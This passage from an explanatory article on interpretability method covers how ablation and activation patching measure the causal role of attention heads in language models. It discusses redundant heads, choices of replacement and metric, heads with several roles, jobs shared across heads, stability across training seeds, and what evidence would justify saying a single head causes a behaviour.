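When either head is enough, removing one at a time suggests that neither matters. When both are needed, each removal costs 4, so the two losses add up to 8 although the gap was only 4. Averaging the last two rows gives each head a tidy 2 in every column, but this hides the difference between the columns. It is more informative to report how far the heads depart from simple addition:

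$$I = g_{12} - g_1 - g_2 + g_0$$

Here g₁₂ is the gap with both heads, g₁ and g₂ are the gaps with only the first or only the second, and g₀ is the gap with neither. I is −4 when either head alone is enough, 4 when both are needed, and 0 when they act independently.

GPT-2 small has a real case of the first kind, with MLPs instead of heads. The model still did the name task well when Wang and colleagues removed any one of the MLPs after the first, but it could no longer do the task when they removed all of those MLPs together.

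Researchers usually run both tests in the table with a pair of prompts, a clean one that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't. Copying a head's output from the corrupted run into the clean run (noising) tests whether the head is necessary. Copying its output from the clean run into the corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that neither result implies the other.

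Calling a late component "sufficient" for a behaviour can be misleading. In one toy example, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination by raising the score for "Prize". Restoring the neuron's activation restores the answer, but only because that activation already contains the head's result.

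Testing every combination of heads is impossible. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, and the 2,304 heads in gpt-oss-120b form about 2.7 million, before counting groups of three or more. Attribution patching is faster. It uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component from two forward passes and one backward pass, according to *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods. But the estimate is linear, so it can miss a head whose removal matters only once another head is gone, which makes the method better for finding candidate heads than for confirming them.

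Redundancy also appears in much larger models. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Sally" after a second mention of "Aunt". When they removed the signal marking Sally as the name of an aunt or uncle from the keys that certain heads read, the model predicted generic aunt names instead. They had to change roughly 3 to 10% of all heads to get this effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention patterns of the other heads. The number of heads that seem responsible therefore depends on whether the rest of the model can respond to the change.

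The same study found that when Haiku is asked whether a banana is yellow, it uses one group of heads that respond when a property fits the object and another that respond when it doesn't. Scaling the output of a single head from either group could switch the answer between "Yes" and "No". But scaling can take a head beyond its normal range, so this doesn't show that one head controls the answer in an ordinary run, where several such heads work together.

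### The replacement and the score change the answer

Suppose a head adds 2 to the gap between Oslo and Rome when the question is about Anna, and −1 when it is about Ben. On the Anna prompt, replacing the head's output with zero reduces the gap by 2. Replacing it with the average over the two prompts reduces the gap by 1.5, and replacing it with the Ben output reduces it by 3. These figures count only direct effects. All three are correct, but each measures the head's output against a different replacement.

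Replacing a head's output with zero often gives the results that are hardest to interpret. Later components may rely on the head's average output as a constant, which zeroing removes, and Wang and colleagues found that zeroing gave noisy results. *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score other models' answers, warns that zeroing also pushes a model into states it doesn't normally reach.

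Averaging over examples removes only what varies among them. All of Wang and colleagues' original sentences contained a repeated name, so averaging over them would have preserved that information. They instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names, separately for each sentence template to keep the grammar the same.

Patching from another prompt gives the most control, but it only tests for what differs between the two prompts. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from the same words in Italian identifies components that carry the language, while patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies those that handle the landmark. Neither test would detect a head that signals that the answer should be a place, even if the model couldn't answer without it.

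How much credit a head gets also depends on the metric. Accuracy and rank change only when one answer overtakes another, so the head that pushes the right answer past its rival can get all the credit, even if ten others contributed just as much. Heimersheim and Nanda most trust the gap between the right and wrong answers' logits. But a corrupted run often gives the wrong answer a high logit, so a patch that merely damages the model can lower that logit and look like support for the right answer. Recording both logits separately reveals this.

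Heads that oppose the right answer make circuits difficult to score. A researcher who misses half of the helpful heads and all of the harmful ones may still recover the model's full performance and wrongly conclude that the circuit is complete. Comparing all of the output probabilities instead penalises departures from the full model in either direction, but it also picks up changes unrelated to the task. Heimersheim and Nanda call this an unsolved problem.

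### One head can do several jobs

*Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) estimates that at least 90% of the heads in GPT-2 small have several unrelated roles. Researchers tend to name a head after the task in which they found it, which can suggest that it does only one thing. *Attention heads of large language models* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reviews a taxonomy of such names, including "memory heads" and "single letter heads".

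*HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) describes an early head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that does three jobs. Earlier work had studied this head because it helps track the width of a line of text. On a broad range of text, it also connects the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776", and the pieces of a long word, such as "interpret" and "ability". The head's queries, keys and outputs formed separate clusters for the three jobs.

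Removing this head would disrupt its handling of years and long words as well as line widths, so a drop in performance would not show which job mattered. Researchers can also know about a job without understanding it. This head attends strongly within years only from 1000 to 1986, and the researchers found that limit only by trying one year after another.

A head's name can also be too narrow. Another head in Haiku was known for choosing answers to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most strongly were multiple-choice questions. It seems to copy whatever content earlier layers have marked as relevant, in multiple-choice questions, dialogue and sentiment classification. The researchers' best guess is that this is a single general function, though they aren't fully convinced.

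They only partly understood a third head. In 98% of 185 made-up sentences, each listing four cities from a country and one foreign city, the country's name attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended to the word "a" because an earlier head had copied information about Zambia there. So a near-perfect result on artificial prompts can describe only part of what a head does.

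As a more direct test for a head with several jobs, Luger and colleagues propose splitting it into single-job heads and checking that together they reproduce the original. Until someone does this, a practical precaution is to change only the part of the head's output that carries the information in question and to measure the effect on unrelated text too.

### One job can be spread over several heads

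In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues looked for jobs that heads share in an 18-layer model. They trained networks with 100,000 features to imitate its attention layers. Each feature could move information using a mixture of a layer's heads in one version, but only a single head in the other. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same error, and its features more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated.

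The result was similar across layers, where a network trained on heads from layers 4 and 10 together needed about half as many active features as two networks trained on the layers separately.

This evidence is indirect, because a mixture can always imitate a single head and so should do at least somewhat better even if most jobs belong to one head. The Anthropic team presented the results as preliminary. In the later *HeadVis* paper, Luger and colleagues still suspected that some jobs are spread over several heads, but had no confirmed example from a real language model. They want to find a behaviour that is hard to interpret in any one head and becomes clear only when several are viewed together. The name-copying circuit isn't such a case, because most of its heads have a recognisable role of their own.

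If heads often share a job, removing them one at a time will underestimate how much each contributes. It would then be better to study a feature, or a direction in the residual stream, to which several heads contribute.

### Do the same heads appear when a model is retrained?

Even a correct account of one head may apply to only one set of trained weights. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-style models in 26 configurations, changing only the random seed between runs of the same configuration. They trained each two-, four- or eight-layer configuration 50 times and each configuration with GPT-2 small's 12-layer design five times.

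A head's stability is the cosine similarity between its attention weights on 100 prompts and those of the most similar head in the same layer of another run, averaged over the other runs. In an eight-layer model, the average stability was 1.0 in the first layer, fell to about 0.70 in the fifth, and rose again towards the end.

The dip in the middle was larger in deeper models, and stability fell further on longer prompts. Since attention weights are never negative, even unrelated patterns can have a cosine similarity well above zero, so 0.70 may be a weaker match than it sounds. The measure also compares where heads attend but not what they write.

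The residual stream was more stable than the heads, which suggests that different sets of heads can produce similar overall states. However, the researchers compared streams with a different measure, which ignores rotations, so the two scores aren't directly comparable. Training with AdamW, an optimiser that steadily shrinks the weights, made heads more stable in the deeper models with almost no change in prediction error.

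Bali and colleagues also removed heads and measured the increase in prediction error. In later layers, removing the less stable heads tended to increase the error more, though the correlations were small and noisy. The heads most tempting to study may therefore be among the least likely to recur.

None of this invalidates a finding about a particular model that people use. But a claim that transformers in general use a certain head for a certain behaviour needs evidence from several training runs, and should probably identify the head by its role rather than by its layer and number.

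### What would justify saying that a head causes a behaviour?

The claim first has to name the model, the behaviour, the two candidate outputs and the kind of prompt. The researcher then needs pairs of new prompts that differ only in what should produce the behaviour, as the questions about Anna and Ben do. Let g₁ be the gap on the first prompt and g₂ the gap on the second. An arrow marks a run in which the head's output comes from the other prompt:

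$$\text{lost} = \frac{g_1 - g_1(h\leftarrow 2)}{g_1-g_2}, \qquad \text{restored} = \frac{g_2(h\leftarrow 1) - g_2}{g_1-g_2}$$

Suppose the gap is +3 for Anna and −3 for Ben. If giving the head its Ben output lowers Anna's gap to −2, the head accounts for 83% of the difference. If giving it its Anna output raises Ben's gap only to −1, it restores 33% of the difference. This head is important, but its effect mostly depends on other heads. The opposite result, with little lost and much restored, would suggest that other heads can produce the same effect.

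Before we say without qualification that one head causes the behaviour, both numbers should be close to 1 on most prompts, and other heads in the same layer should score far lower. The head's output should also stay within its normal range, and a second kind of replacement should give a similar result. Even a striking direct attribution or attention pattern is not enough evidence on its own.

A high score doesn't show where the choice was made, because a late head may only pass on what earlier heads computed. Settling that requires path patching into the head's queries, keys and values. Claiming that later layers amplify the head also requires path patching from the head to the logits, to measure its direct effect.

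Few heads are likely to meet this standard. In GPT-2 small, three name mover heads share the copying, inhibition heads steer them, and backup heads can replace them. We can fairly say that a name mover copies the name in sentences of this form, but not that any single name mover causes the model to answer "Mary".
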